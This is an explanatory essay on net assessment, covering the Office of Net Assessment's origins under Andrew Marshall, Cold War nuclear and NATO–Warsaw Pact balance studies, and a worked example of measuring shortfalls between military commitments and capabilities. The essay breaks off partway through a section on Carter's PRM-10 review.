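# Net assessment as a way to measure gaps between commitments and capabilities

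## What net assessment is and what a gap means

Net assessment is a method for comparing a country's military position with a rival's over a long period, usually decades, to identify the country's problems and opportunities. It covers both sides' plans, budgets and habits as well as their forces. Analysts leave the officials they serve to decide how to respond to the findings. The method took its present form during the Cold War in the Office of Net Assessment, a small unit of the Pentagon.

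Andrew Marshall became the first Director of Net Assessment on 18 October 1973 and held the post until he retired in January 2015, serving every president from Richard Nixon to Barack Obama. He had trained as an economist and spent more than twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied nuclear strategy for the American military, before joining the staff of the National Security Council in 1972. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth abolished the Office in March 2025 and restored it later that year with a smaller budget.

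### The definitions

Practitioners define net assessment differently, perhaps because they had no textbook to learn it from. In *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, Skypek (2010) reconstructed the method from declassified memoranda and interviews with staff of the Office of Net Assessment. He found only a few articles by former practitioners and the courses they taught at a handful of universities. Most people had learned the work by apprenticeship.

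Eliot Cohen, a military assistant to Andrew Marshall in the 1980s, called net assessment "the appraisal of military balances", where a balance is a comparison of two or more forces in both numbers and quality. Stephen Rosen, a civilian who worked in the Office of Net Assessment, called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Cohen's definition focuses on how the forces compare, while Rosen's brings in the ministries, armed services and weapons designers behind them, and how they affect one another in peacetime. For instance, one side's new bomber may lead the other to spend on air defence.

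In a 1966 RAND paper, Marshall argued that a country's military power can be estimated only relative to another country's, and he warned against estimating it by counting forces and equipment. His example was the German attack of 1940, which broke the French and British armies although the two sides were roughly equal in both. Skypek puts the Allies ahead in overall numbers but notes that the Germans had more troops in the sector where they broke through. The totals also didn't reflect how the Germans planned to fight.

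The official definition is broader than Cohen's or Rosen's. The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009) defines net assessment as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors behind the relative military strength of nations. Its purpose is to alert senior defence officials to problems and opportunities that merit a closer look.

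None of this tells a newcomer how to do net assessment, as Bracken (2006) complained in *Net Assessment*, a guide for military officers. Bracken, a Yale professor who had worked with the method for years, calls it a practice, rather than an art like military judgment or a science like chemistry. He compares it to managing a business, where a manager draws on accounting, marketing and forecasting, and can get better at each.

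He also takes his explanation of the word "net" from business. A firm subtracts its costs from its gross revenue to get its net profit, and an assessor likewise combines the actions of both sides to get an overall result. American defence analysts call their own side Blue and the adversary Red, after the teams in a war game.

Bracken's best illustration is RAND's overestimate of the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s. The engines of the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. A few intelligence officials knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND's analysts. RAND's studies of Soviet striking power were therefore badly skewed, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it. Many people assumed that somebody was combining what the intelligence agencies knew with what the military planned, but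 nobody was.

The comparison with profit is imperfect because a firm counts its costs and revenue in the same currency, while an assessor has no common unit for Soviet training manuals and American tanks. Much of what matters in a balance consists of asymmetries, which are lasting differences in how two competitors are organised, equipped or inclined to act that give one of them an advantage. In Bracken's example, General Motors in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. It overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which handled inventory and production in a fundamentally different way that a count of factories and workers would not have shown, and it lost market share to them for thirty years.

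### Commitment, capability and gap

Using this kind of comparison to measure whether a promise is backed by enough means requires three more terms. A commitment is an outcome that a state or an organisation has said it will secure. A capability is what that state or organisation could do with the means it has, at a stated time and against stated opposition. The gap is the means that the commitment requires at a given time, minus the means available then, so a positive gap is a shortfall and a negative gap is a surplus.

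The qualifications in the definition of capability change what is counted. If Blue owns nine brigades (formations of a few thousand soldiers each) and three of them need two months to reach the front, Blue has six brigades in the first week of a war. Reputation is also an unreliable measure of capability. The journalist John Gunther spent the summer of 1941 interviewing leaders in Japan, Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere, and wrote that October that Britain was, "as everyone knows", the strongest military power in Asia. Within months, according to Bracken, events had shown Britain to be a distant third behind the United States and Japan.

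In an invented example, Blue has promised to hold a border against Red, and Blue's planners judge that this takes one Blue brigade for every two of Red's. Red has 24 brigades, so Blue needs 12. It has 9, which leaves it 3 short. If Red adds 2 brigades a year for five years, it will have 34 and Blue will need 17. The shortfall will then have grown from 3 to 8, even though Blue still has 9 brigades.

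The gap after *t* years is (24 + 2*t*)/2 − 9, or 3 + *t*, so Blue falls one brigade further behind each year if it adds none. It would have to add one a year to stay 3 short, and 8 in total to close the gap by the fifth year. If it raised 2 in that time, a Blue minister could truthfully report that the army had grown by 22 per cent, even though the gap had doubled from 3 to 6.

Everything here hangs on the ratio of one to two, and a ratio like that is a judgment about terrain, training and who attacks first. Other planners might choose another one:

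| Brigades that Blue needs | Gap today | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One for every three of Red's | −1 (one to spare) | 2.3 |
| One for every two of Red's | 3 | 8 |
| Two for every three of Red's | 7 | 13.7 |

The planners who chose these ratios would disagree about whether Blue has a problem today, but they would all agree that its position is getting worse. At least in this example, a mistake in the ratio changes the size of the gap but not its direction, which is one good reason to look at long trends. According to Skypek, the Office's scenarios typically ran twenty to twenty-five years ahead. This is the planning span of an assessment, and a short span can hide a large change. Bracken observed in 2006 that China's military capacity changed little from year to year, yet the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan had grown from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years.

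Trends can change. Red may run out of money, or Blue may find a better way to fight, so that one brigade can hold off three instead of two. In the fifth year, that discovery alone would cut the gap from 8 brigades to 2.3. An assessor who only counted brigades would not foresee this, which was Marshall's point about 1940.

In a 1973 memorandum, Marshall used "diagnosis" to mean determining whether there is a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what causes it. Blue does have a problem. It is 3 brigades short, and the gap grows by one brigade a year because Red is building and Blue is not. It is up to Blue's government to decide whether to raise troops, find an ally, fortify the border or withdraw the promise.

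### What other kinds of analysis would find

An intelligence analyst writing a threat assessment of the same border would report that Red has 24 brigades and will probably have 34 in five years. Both figures would be right, but Blue's government couldn't judge from them whether to worry, because a threat assessment leaves out Blue. Marshall contrasted threat assessments with net assessments in these terms in 1973. Ray Cline, who directed intelligence and research at the State Department, had done the same two years earlier in a memorandum. It is now on file with the reply from Nixon's national security adviser, *Letter to Ray S. Cline from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971). Cline wrote that an intelligence estimate traditionally deals only with foreign forces, whereas a net assessment relates them to American strengths, weaknesses and courses of action.

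Cline's own example shows that the line is hard to keep. In 1970 the intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces. To judge whether Soviet missiles could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos, the analysts had to allow for how much blast the silos could withstand, which is a fact about Blue. They also sketched three possible American forces and considered how Moscow might respond to each. Cline still did not call the estimate a true net assessment. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, showed some sympathy for the view that a full comparison would be more useful to policymakers, but said he had no authority to prepare one.

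An adversary may keep its weaknesses and strengths secret, but facts about one's own side can also be hard to get. In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a book of essays on the method, Hoffman takes the word "net" to mean that assessors must evaluate their own side as hard-headedly as the adversary. Cohen, who had seen the Office from the inside, warned that the armed services are not always eager to give a civilian office assessments critical of their own readiness.

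Systems analysis also differs from net assessment in that the analyst needs a fixed objective, a list of options and a model that connects them before starting. A systems analyst at Blue's defence ministry would take the shortfall of 3 brigades as given, list ways to cover it (more infantry, more artillery, a minefield), cost each one and look for the cheapest that works. Both methods can take a long view. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955), a RAND paper, described military systems analysis as an extension of the operations research of the Second World War, the mathematical study of military operations, to broader and longer-range problems such as the composition of forces.

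Bracken calls this problem structure, and says that most questions in net assessment lack it, at least at first. Nobody has yet settled whether brigades are the right thing to count, or whether Red intends to cross that border at all. He adds that optimising methods mislead when the rival does not optimise. Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous designers got a disproportionate share of the defence budget year after year, and analysts who assumed the resulting weapons reflected a carefully calculated strategy misjudged Soviet strategy. Bracken is an advocate, and some of his evidence weakens the contrast. By his account, the first operations research study was an impromptu two-hour look at fighter losses in the Battle of France, and it helped persuade London not to send more forces to the continent. He thinks only later practitioners came to prefer complex models. The looser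 method also has a drawback. In September 1972 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, opposed a proposed net assessment partly because no well-understood method for doing one existed, according to a chronology filed with Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973).

Finally, a financial auditor checks money against records. An auditor of Blue's army would ask whether the legislature voted the funds for nine brigades, whether the ministry spent them on nine brigades, and whether the receipts agree. In the fifth year of the example, the answer to all three questions could be yes even though Blue is 8 brigades short, because Blue's accounts don't change when Red raises a brigade.

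### What the method cannot measure by itself

Net assessment compares competitors. It was not designed to check whether promises are kept, and none of the definitions above mentions promises. The Department of Defense directive comes closest, by requiring objective analyses of policy, strategy, goals and objectives on request or when the need arises. An assessor can therefore measure a broken promise only if someone has written the promise down as an outcome to be achieved against opposition.

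The size of a gap depends on who words the commitment and how. Suppose that Blue's government had promised only to keep nine brigades on the border. In the fifth year, the gap under that promise would be zero. Under a promise to hold the border against Red, the same nine brigades leave it eight short. A government that wants to avoid failing therefore has a reason to prefer the first wording. It can also make a commitment too vague to measure. Bracken mentions the argument that the United States should have a "strong military second to none", which hardly anyone could oppose and nobody could translate into a number of brigades. He says a strategy that leaves out people, organisation and technology is little more than "a set of isolated hopes".

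Some promises do not involve Red. If Blue promises to build a hospital by a certain date, no rival is increasing how much Blue has to build, and an auditor and a building inspector can together determine whether Blue has kept its promise.

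## 1953 to 1976: how the method arose and how it works

Most features of net assessment began as corrections to earlier ways of comparing the United States with the Soviet Union. Some earlier comparisons covered only nuclear war, and others listed each side's forces without estimating what would happen if they fought. Andrew Marshall learned of these weaknesses while working at RAND, and by the end of 1973 he had his own method and an office in which to practise it.

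### A nuclear war every year

The first regular comparisons at presidential level came from a small, secret committee of the National Security Council (NSC), the body that advises the president on foreign and defence policy. Skypek credits President Eisenhower with creating it, but the directive he cites is dated 19 January 1953, the day before Eisenhower took office. The committee's members came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and two committees concerned with domestic security. After two name changes, it became permanent in 1955 as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

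At first the studies examined a Soviet attack on the United States in more detail than an American attack on the Soviet bloc. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries, beginning with a report of November 1954. That report describes a hypothetical attack in mid-1957 by some 1,000 Soviet long-range bombers, whose crews would have little chance of returning. It estimates that an attack at high altitude would kill 9.6 million people in industrial areas, or 4.4 million if people left the cities in time. The Subcommittee did not receive instructions to examine the American attack in similar detail until 1956.

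The report of 23 January 1956 covered two hypothetical wars, and Eisenhower recorded its findings in his diary. The United States would suffer "practically total economic collapse" and need at least six months to a year to restore any kind of working order. The federal government would be gone, and the states would have to improvise a new one. About 65 per cent of the population would need medical care, and most of them would have no chance of getting it. Marshall wrote in 1973 that the Subcommittee's analyses had considerably affected how senior policymakers saw the nuclear balance.

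Later reports set the losses of the two sides next to each other:

| Report | Date of the imagined war | American deaths | Deaths on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | mid-1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc, including China |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | autumn 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China |

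In 1958 the Subcommittee judged that the balance of strength after such a war would favour the United States, and in 1962 it still called the American strategic posture superior. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first. President Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

The Subcommittee also began to compare wars across several years. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (1958) had based its comparison on one scenario, a Soviet surprise attack in mid-1961. According to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* (1963), the staff now gamed a war on 1 July of every year from 1964 to 1968. Some of these wars began with an American pre-emptive attack and others with a Soviet one. The president had asked in his directive for the significant trends, and a series of wars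 can show which way the balance is moving. Skypek writes that the evaluations typically looked up to two years ahead, but the declassified summaries look further, from about two and a half years in 1958 to five in 1963.

In December 1964 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked for the abolition of the Subcommittee, which judged the forces he was responsible for. He argued that it duplicated work by the Joint Chiefs and his own office, and that its final report was inadequate as a "basis for planning guidance". The National Security Archive gives more weight to his desire to protect his own authority and his dislike of the report. The White House agreed to his request and ended the Subcommittee in March 1965.

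The government also lost track of what the Subcommittee had learned. In late 1963 the Subcommittee produced a report on managing and terminating a war with the Soviet Union. Bracken describes a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which Herman Kahn, of the Hudson Institute, said that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war, because two junior people had spent a couple of days on it and the entire Department of Defense had done less. Bracken uses the story to show that large organisations overlook important questions, but nobody in his account mentioned the 1963 report.

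### Why Marshall distrusted lists

The Subcommittee asked what would happen in a war, but most public comparisons only listed divisions, aircraft and budgets. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called such tables an evasion of the problem because they do not show what one country's forces could do against another's. His typical case was the yearbook of the Institute of Strategic Studies. He found it very useful as a description, but its editors left all judgment about the balance to their readers.

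He also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is more powerful than B, and B more powerful than C, then A is more powerful than C. Anyone who ranks countries from strongest to weakest assumes this, but geography alone can make it false. An island with a strong navy might defeat a coastal country, and the coastal country might defeat its landlocked neighbour, while the island has no way of reaching the neighbour.

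Marshall described one measure that took geography into account. Analysts had drawn lines on a map of Asia to show how far from home the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied, using existing roads, railways and ports. The two countries could support equal forces where their lines met. The lines met rather far inside the continent, although many people had assumed that China would have the advantage near India's northern border.

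Marshall thought the most developed estimates came from cost-effectiveness studies, in which analysts worked out how alternative American forces would fare in a range of possible wars. Someone still had to decide how much weight to give each war. The analysts also tended to assume that both sides would use their forces equally well, which the history of war gave no reason to expect. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". The French and British defeat in 1940 is hard to explain without these factors, so the later method covers doctrine and training as well as equipment.

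Marshall called ignorance of how governments and armed forces behave the most crippling deficiency. He and Joseph Loftus, a RAND colleague, had reconstructed the growth of Soviet forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. Other analysts usually assumed that Moscow had a doctrine and a set of objectives, and deduced its choice of weapons from them. Marshall and Loftus concluded that these explanations were substantially wrong, because the choices came out of bargaining inside a large bureaucracy. Studies of business firms had shown similar habits, with senior managers choosing among the few alternatives that lower levels sent up and often taking the first satisfactory one. Firms also turned a single painful or pleasant episode into a lasting rule.

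RAND's own mistake about Soviet bomber engines came from an American bureaucratic habit of dividing a problem among departments. Bracken argues that the error distorted judgments of how much risk the United States was taking. He gives no figures for how many bombers would have failed, so the size of the error is unclear, but his remedy does not depend on it. He says somebody must have the job of combining intelligence about Red with Blue's plans.

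### From the White House to the Pentagon

After 1965 nobody had that job. Intelligence on Soviet weapons had also become harder to gather once the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963. The United States could learn much less by sampling the air for traces of Soviet tests, and analysts relied more on extrapolation from technical data. The Pentagon set up an Office of Net Technical Assessment, whose staff compared American and Soviet weapons but did not address the wider competition.

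President Nixon was dissatisfied with what the CIA told him about Soviet forces. In March 1971 James Schlesinger, a friend of Marshall's from RAND, completed a review of the intelligence agencies and blamed much of their poor analysis on their convoluted organisation. Nixon reorganised them in November and created a Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff, with Marshall in charge. The group's main task was to monitor the reorganisation, and its second was to compare American capabilities with those of threatening foreign governments. A month later the Department of Defense created its own post of Director of Net Assessment.

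More than a year passed without a national assessment. Marshall explained why in a memorandum of 7 March 1973, held in the file of Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment*. In August 1972 he had proposed a comparison of the American and Soviet military establishments. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, objected to the lack of an agreed method and to giving the work to an interdepartmental group. In October Kissinger agreed to begin with a short study of definitions, but only after the presidential election. In the memorandum, Marshall offered Kissinger five options, from ordering the original studies at once to giving up. He recommended asking Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson, to agree to one small study.

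Marshall wrote that the option that began with definitions, in which an interdepartmental group would be asked how to do net assessment, was unlikely to produce much of value. He advised Kissinger to see it as a "ploy to get the major players materially involved". Three weeks later, Kissinger (1973) ordered such a study in *National Security Study Memorandum 178*. A group of officials from the State Department, the Department of Defense and the CIA, chaired by Marshall, had until 15 May to define the process, discuss methods and propose procedures.

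Marshall's group proposed a standing committee to oversee the assessments. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected on 31 May. He considered the concept ill-defined and believed that the Joint Chiefs, not civilians, should assess military matters. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied a day later. He largely supported Marshall, but he too wanted a clearer definition so that the new work would not duplicate existing studies. Marshall told Kissinger on 21 June that there would be no problem if the Secretary of Defense created a "focal point" for net assessment in his immediate office. Otherwise the work might get caught up in disputes over authority. Schlesinger, who was about to become Secretary, had promised to create such a focal point.

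Kissinger announced Nixon's approval at the end of June in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. According to Marshall's own summary of the comments, everyone except Moorer found the process suitable and wanted to start "without further ado".

Moorer had a point about the definition. Laird had raised the same difficulty, and Marshall believed in 1972 that the analytical methods for effective assessments did not yet exist. Moorer's case against civilians is weaker. Eliot Cohen, who later served in the Office, gave three reasons for putting civilians in charge. Officers change posts every two or three years, they find it harder to keep a policymaker's perspective, and they tend to see themselves as apolitical experts who avoid difficult political questions. The last two are generalisations that many officers would dispute. But turnover matters for a method that involves following a rival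 over decades, and Marshall stayed for forty-one years. He also did not exclude officers, and chose a lieutenant general, Glenn Kent, to lead one of his first Pentagon studies, on the Middle East war of October 1973.

*National Security Study Memorandum 186* (Kissinger, 1973), issued on 1 September, ordered the first national net assessment. The assessment was to compare what the United States and the Soviet Union paid to produce, maintain and operate similar forces, starting with ground forces. The first report was due on 1 November. Marshall moved to the Pentagon in October. Rear Admiral S. D. Cramer's record of a meeting there on 2 November shows that the comparison of ground forces was still in progress. According to papers attached to the record, one difficulty was that detailed descriptions of the forces, "especially our own", were not readily available. On 27 November the power to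 commission net assessments passed from the White House to the Secretary of Defense.

Bracken thinks the White House is a poor place for such work because its staff spend their time coordinating daily business. The record partly supports his view, since nearly two years passed between Nixon's reorganisation and the order for the first assessment, but Laird's Pentagon caused much of the delay. Moving to the Pentagon gave Marshall better access to information about American forces, but it also meant working for the official responsible for them. Only nine years earlier, another Secretary of Defense had asked to end the Net Evaluation Subcommittee.

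### How an assessment proceeds

Marshall set out the method in several memoranda. The best known is "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments", whose date is uncertain. Skypek cites it with the date 10 April 1973 but presents some of its contents as Marshall's views in 1972. Both dates may be right, because Marshall may have circulated an older text again in April. When he wrote to Kissinger in March 1973, he attached a "previously sent" paper on improving the analysis of defence issues.

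He wanted assessors to give the president and his advisers a diagnosis: whether a problem existed, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. He did not expect a formula to produce the answers, and called "sustained hard intellectual effort" an assessor's most productive resource.

An assessor begins by choosing a balance, which may be regional, such as Northeast Asia, or functional, such as naval or nuclear forces. At the meeting of 2 November 1973, Marshall described the procedure he planned to use in the Pentagon. His staff would list possible subjects, the Secretary would rank them, and a steering group would then discuss who should do each study and on what terms. Schlesinger's curiosity shaped the early list. He wanted to know whether the United States was pricing itself out of the market in defence, and why its allies seemed to get so little military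 effectiveness for their money.

The next decision is what to measure. Marshall's list went well beyond weapons to include training, logistics, how each side designed its equipment, and how its purchasing habits affected costs and delivery times. Stephen Rosen, who worked in the Office, found much of the Pentagon's data imprecise or out of date. A Department of Defense (1974) memorandum agreed with the essential message of a draft naval net assessment but called its measures and comparisons "still rather crude". Anyone with moderate knowledge of the subject could attack them and partly discredit the whole assessment, even if its message was correct.

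The October 1973 war gave officials a way to check measures they had so far applied mostly on paper, because Israel had fought with American weapons and its opponents with Soviet ones. But tank losses in the desert are of little use in judging a war in Germany until an assessor has answered the questions attached to Cramer's record. Those questions were whether the Arab armies had followed Soviet doctrine, how closely they resembled the Soviet armies in Europe, what difference European terrain and weather would make, and whether Soviet equipment had fallen short of its nominal performance, and if so, why.

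Assessors study trends to judge whether a problem is growing. They look back more than twenty years as well as forward, according to a 1990 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, as summarised by USAID, the American development agency. Skypek gives an example with two invented countries, Green and its neighbour Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision weapons for them. Its economy then grows quickly, and it buys the weapons. An assessor in Orange who had tracked only the number of aircraft would have seen a gradual increase and missed the jump in what they could do. An assessor who had also tracked Green's economy and its lack of precision weapons could have warned of the jump.

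Doctrine, the way a military organisation intends to fight, helps explain what its forces are for. If Green's air force moved from defensive to offensive doctrine, for example, Orange would have to reconsider what the same aircraft were for. But published doctrine can mislead. In his 1966 paper Marshall observed that Soviet military journals stagnated under Stalin, yet in those years Moscow began its atomic weapons and missile programmes and its large investment in air defence. After Stalin's death Soviet officers debated doctrine at length, but the forces changed very little. Western analysts also tended to read a tank marshal's articles as his personal opinion, when he was probably speaking for the tank forces in a contest over resources.

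Analysts can often answer Marshall's question about causes by looking at asymmetries between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research institute, he and Loftus thought the German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on territorial air defence and on nuclear forces that could reach Europe. The Soviet Union also had a separate and very influential air defence service, which the United States did not. An analyst who took the American arrangement as normal would find the Soviet spending irrational. Marshall continued to study such differences at the Pentagon, and in May 1976 RAND held a workshop at his request on asymmetries in how the two countries exploited technology.

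Planners often overlooked asymmetries, a habit Marshall called the "symmetry syndrome". They responded to an opponent's bombers by buying bombers of their own, although air defences might have been a better answer. He saw the same habit in diplomacy. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted warning of missile launches and long-range bomber flights, while Soviet delegates worried about ground forces massing in Central Europe. Each side tried to convince the other that it was mistaken. Marshall thought the West could have offered a trade in which Soviet inspectors watched Western ground forces and Western inspectors watched Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed it, because negotiators assumed that an agreement had to treat both sides identically.

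Assessors then test their ideas with scenarios and war games. In a basic game, one team plays Blue, another plays Red, and a third, Control, acts as a neutral referee. Playing should make people think as Red would and so protect them from mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks as they do. But players are a poor substitute for a bureaucracy. In a RAND planning game called SAFE, Red and Blue teams designed forces year by year within budget limits. The teams spent more efficiently than real armed forces do and scrapped ineffective weapons faster. They also put more of their budgets into research and new equipment, and less into manpower and upkeep.

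The scenarios look twenty to twenty-five years ahead, although Marshall had argued in 1966 that forecasting beyond four or five years required an understanding of military decisions that nobody had. Nearer forecasts are easier because most of a military budget in any year goes to programmes already under way, so an opponent's present forces are a fair guide to its forces in the near future. For the longer term, the Office used several plausible futures instead of one forecast. This helps when the same problem appears in most of them, but whoever writes the scenarios must still rely on the same limited understanding of the rival to judge which futures are plausible.

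Skypek's outline of a finished assessment has two parts and no heading for recommendations. The first part gives the political and military context: trends, differences in doctrine, how each side sees the other, and the scenarios. The second assesses the balance, setting out the asymmetries and opportunities, the effect of third countries and alliances, and the questions that need more work.

Marshall's memorandum of 26 August 1976, "The Future of the Strategic Balance", shows how the four questions work in practice, although Skypek only summarises it. American policy rested on assured destruction, the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a nuclear attack. The problem Marshall saw was that Soviet programmes would erode that ability. It was getting worse because Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and could increasingly threaten American missiles in their silos.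 Part of the cause was that Soviet leaders did not share the American view of assured destruction. They were protecting officials and civilians, dispersing industry and storing grain, as a government would if it meant to survive a nuclear war. Skypek's summary contains no figure for the size of the problem.

Accuracy matters so much because its effect on the chance of destroying a small, hard target is far from proportional. The usual measure is the circular error probable, *c*, the radius around the aiming point within which half the warheads land. If misses are normally distributed and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *r*, the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²). When *r* and *c* are both 200 metres, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving *c* to 100 metres raises it to about 94 per cent, a change that a count of missiles would not show.

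### Diagnosis without recommendation

Marshall wanted assessors to provide "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". This is the most contestable of his rules, because a busy official may well ask why the people who understand a problem best shouldn't also recommend what to do about it.

Part of the reason is that the Secretary makes the decisions. At the November meeting Marshall said he would give each finished study to the Secretary "for his use as he sees fit", and Bracken likewise considers the choice of strategy the policymaker's job. The Office also depended on the armed services for information about American forces. If it had backed one service's bomber against another's missile, the losing service would have had a reason to withhold data later. Moorer's protest shows that suspicion was easily raised.

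Marshall's account of large organisations suggests another argument for this rule, although he did not make it himself. If senior officials tend to accept the first satisfactory alternative that reaches them, they will often consider only the remedy attached to the diagnosis. An analyst who favours a remedy may also describe the problem to suit it. Leaving the remedy out gives officials a reason to look for several.

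In practice, assessors find it hard to avoid recommending remedies. The questions for the study of the October 1973 war included whether the differences between Israeli and American tactics suggested "any fixes that should be made". Calling something an opportunity also partly recommends it. An assessment that omits remedies, however, leaves out information that a minister needs, such as whether Blue could afford to close a gap. If it could not, the sensible course may be to withdraw the promise, and the minister should know this as early as possible.

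The greater harm comes when nobody acts. In the earlier example, Blue is 3 brigades short of what its promise to hold the border requires, and it falls one further behind each year. If its government can raise 2 brigades a year once it decides to act, the gap will then close by one a year. If it acts on the diagnosis at once, Blue will be short for three years. If it waits five years, the gap will grow to 8 and take eight more years to close, so Blue will be short for thirteen years in total. In general, a delay of *d* years leaves Blue short for 3 + 2*d* years. The Office could report the problem correctly in each of the five years of waiting and have no effect on the gap.

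In 1957 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee called for air defences, fallout shelters, protected missile sites and better warning systems. It made similar recommendations in later reports, which suggests that it did not think the government had done enough. It had more effect in 1958, when Eisenhower asked it to compare possible targets for American retaliation. The staff found that a mixture of military and urban-industrial targets would deter best, and their study led to the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960.

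The Office's record also suggests that its influence depended on whether senior officials wanted its findings. Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, told Skypek that its assessments had the most influence under Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, and the least under his successor, Caspar Weinberger. Marshall ran the Office under the same rule for both secretaries. Brown sent findings on the nuclear balance to the White House, and according to Watts, Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980 drew on them. The directive gave the president a wider range of limited nuclear options and explicitly targeted the Soviet leadership. It was consistent with the doubts about assured destruction that Marshall had expressed four years earlier. Watts is not a neutral witness, and Skypek concedes that the Office's influence is difficult to measure. Still, the episode suggests that a diagnosis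 can affect policy without a recommendation if a senior official takes it up.

Under Weinberger the Office had no such reader, and its procedures did little to compensate. The arrangement Nixon approved in June 1973 would have sent every finished assessment to an interdepartmental committee for review, so several officials would have received the same diagnosis. In the Pentagon, Marshall's steering group could comment on a study in progress, but the finished paper went to the Secretary, who could ignore it.

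## 1973 to 1989: NATO's promise to defend Central Europe

According to Skypek, net assessors devoted much of their effort during the Cold War to two balances: the nuclear balance and the balance of conventional (non-nuclear) forces on either side of divided Germany. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, had promised to defend West Germany. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies kept many more divisions near the border than NATO did. Officials, RAND analysts and professors spent more than fifteen years trying to determine whether NATO could keep its promise, and they still disagreed when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

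### The promise and the forces

NATO called its strategy forward defence. The RAND study *An Unfavorable Situation* (Thomson, 1988) describes a plan to hold a heavily defended line near West Germany's eastern frontier, which was 650 to 750 kilometres long, with a covering force in front of the line to delay and weaken the attackers. NATO had little room to retreat because the Rhine ran only 150 to 200 kilometres behind the frontier, and Hamburg and Bremen lay close to the border. West Germany's participation in NATO also depended on the alliance protecting all West German territory.

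It was less clear how long NATO had to hold the line. Its doctrine of flexible response, adopted in 1967, left open the use of nuclear weapons if conventional defence failed. On a strict reading, the conventional forces had to stop the attack, and any loss of territory was a defeat. On a looser reading, they only had to give governments time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance* (Davis, 1988) reports that General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe for much of the 1980s, said he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons after a week or so. A week of resistance might have kept the promise on the looser reading but would have broken it on the strict one. Thomson leaned towards the strict reading because he wanted to know how a purely conventional war would end.

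In peacetime NATO had the equivalent of about 34 divisions in West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, counting three brigades as a division. The Warsaw Pact had 57 in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 26 of them Soviet. Both sides could bring in more. The United States stored equipment in Europe for six extra divisions, whose soldiers would arrive by air. Britain planned to send roughly one division, and France had seven small ones at home. The Soviet Union could send 40 to 80, depending on how many of its reserves it committed.

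These figures give very different ratios, depending on who takes part:

| Forces counted | Warsaw Pact divisions | NATO divisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 57 | 34 | 1.7 |
| In place, without the East Europeans | 26 | 34 | 0.8 |
| Reinforced, with 40 more Soviet divisions | 97 | 48 | 2.0 |
| The same, without the seven divisions from France | 97 | 41 | 2.4 |
| Reinforced, with 80 more Soviet divisions | 137 | 48 | 2.9 |

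American divisions arriving later by sea would lower the last three ratios.

Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that their East European allies would fight. Soviet troops had put down uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and had come close to invading Poland in 1980 and 1981. Soviet supply lines to Germany also ran through Poland. Thomson still thought analysts should expect the East Europeans to fight. He argued that Soviet leaders would probably not attack if they doubted their allies, so the allies would almost certainly take part in any war that did begin. This is a reasonable way to plan for the worst, but it leaves out the possibility that Soviet leaders would trust their allies and be wrong.

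### Two government assessments

The first national net assessment covered American and Soviet ground forces. Analysts had to report on the state of the competition, its trends, each side's advantages, and the resulting problems and opportunities. Skypek considers the assessment typical of the method but gives none of its findings. Comparing the two armies could not have shown whether NATO could hold West Germany, because most of the divisions on both sides of the border belonged to other countries. Officials had proposed the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact as a separate subject in April 1973.

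President Carter ordered a much broader study soon after he took office. The White House's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC-10* (1977), known as PRM-10, called for an examination of American strategy and capabilities in two concurrent parts. The political scientist Samuel Huntington directed the first, a net assessment. He sent his first results, *PRM/NSC-10 Comprehensive Net Assessment Interim Report* (Huntington 1977), to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on 1 April. A committee chaired by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, was responsible for the second, a review of force posture, meaning the size, equipment and location of American forces.

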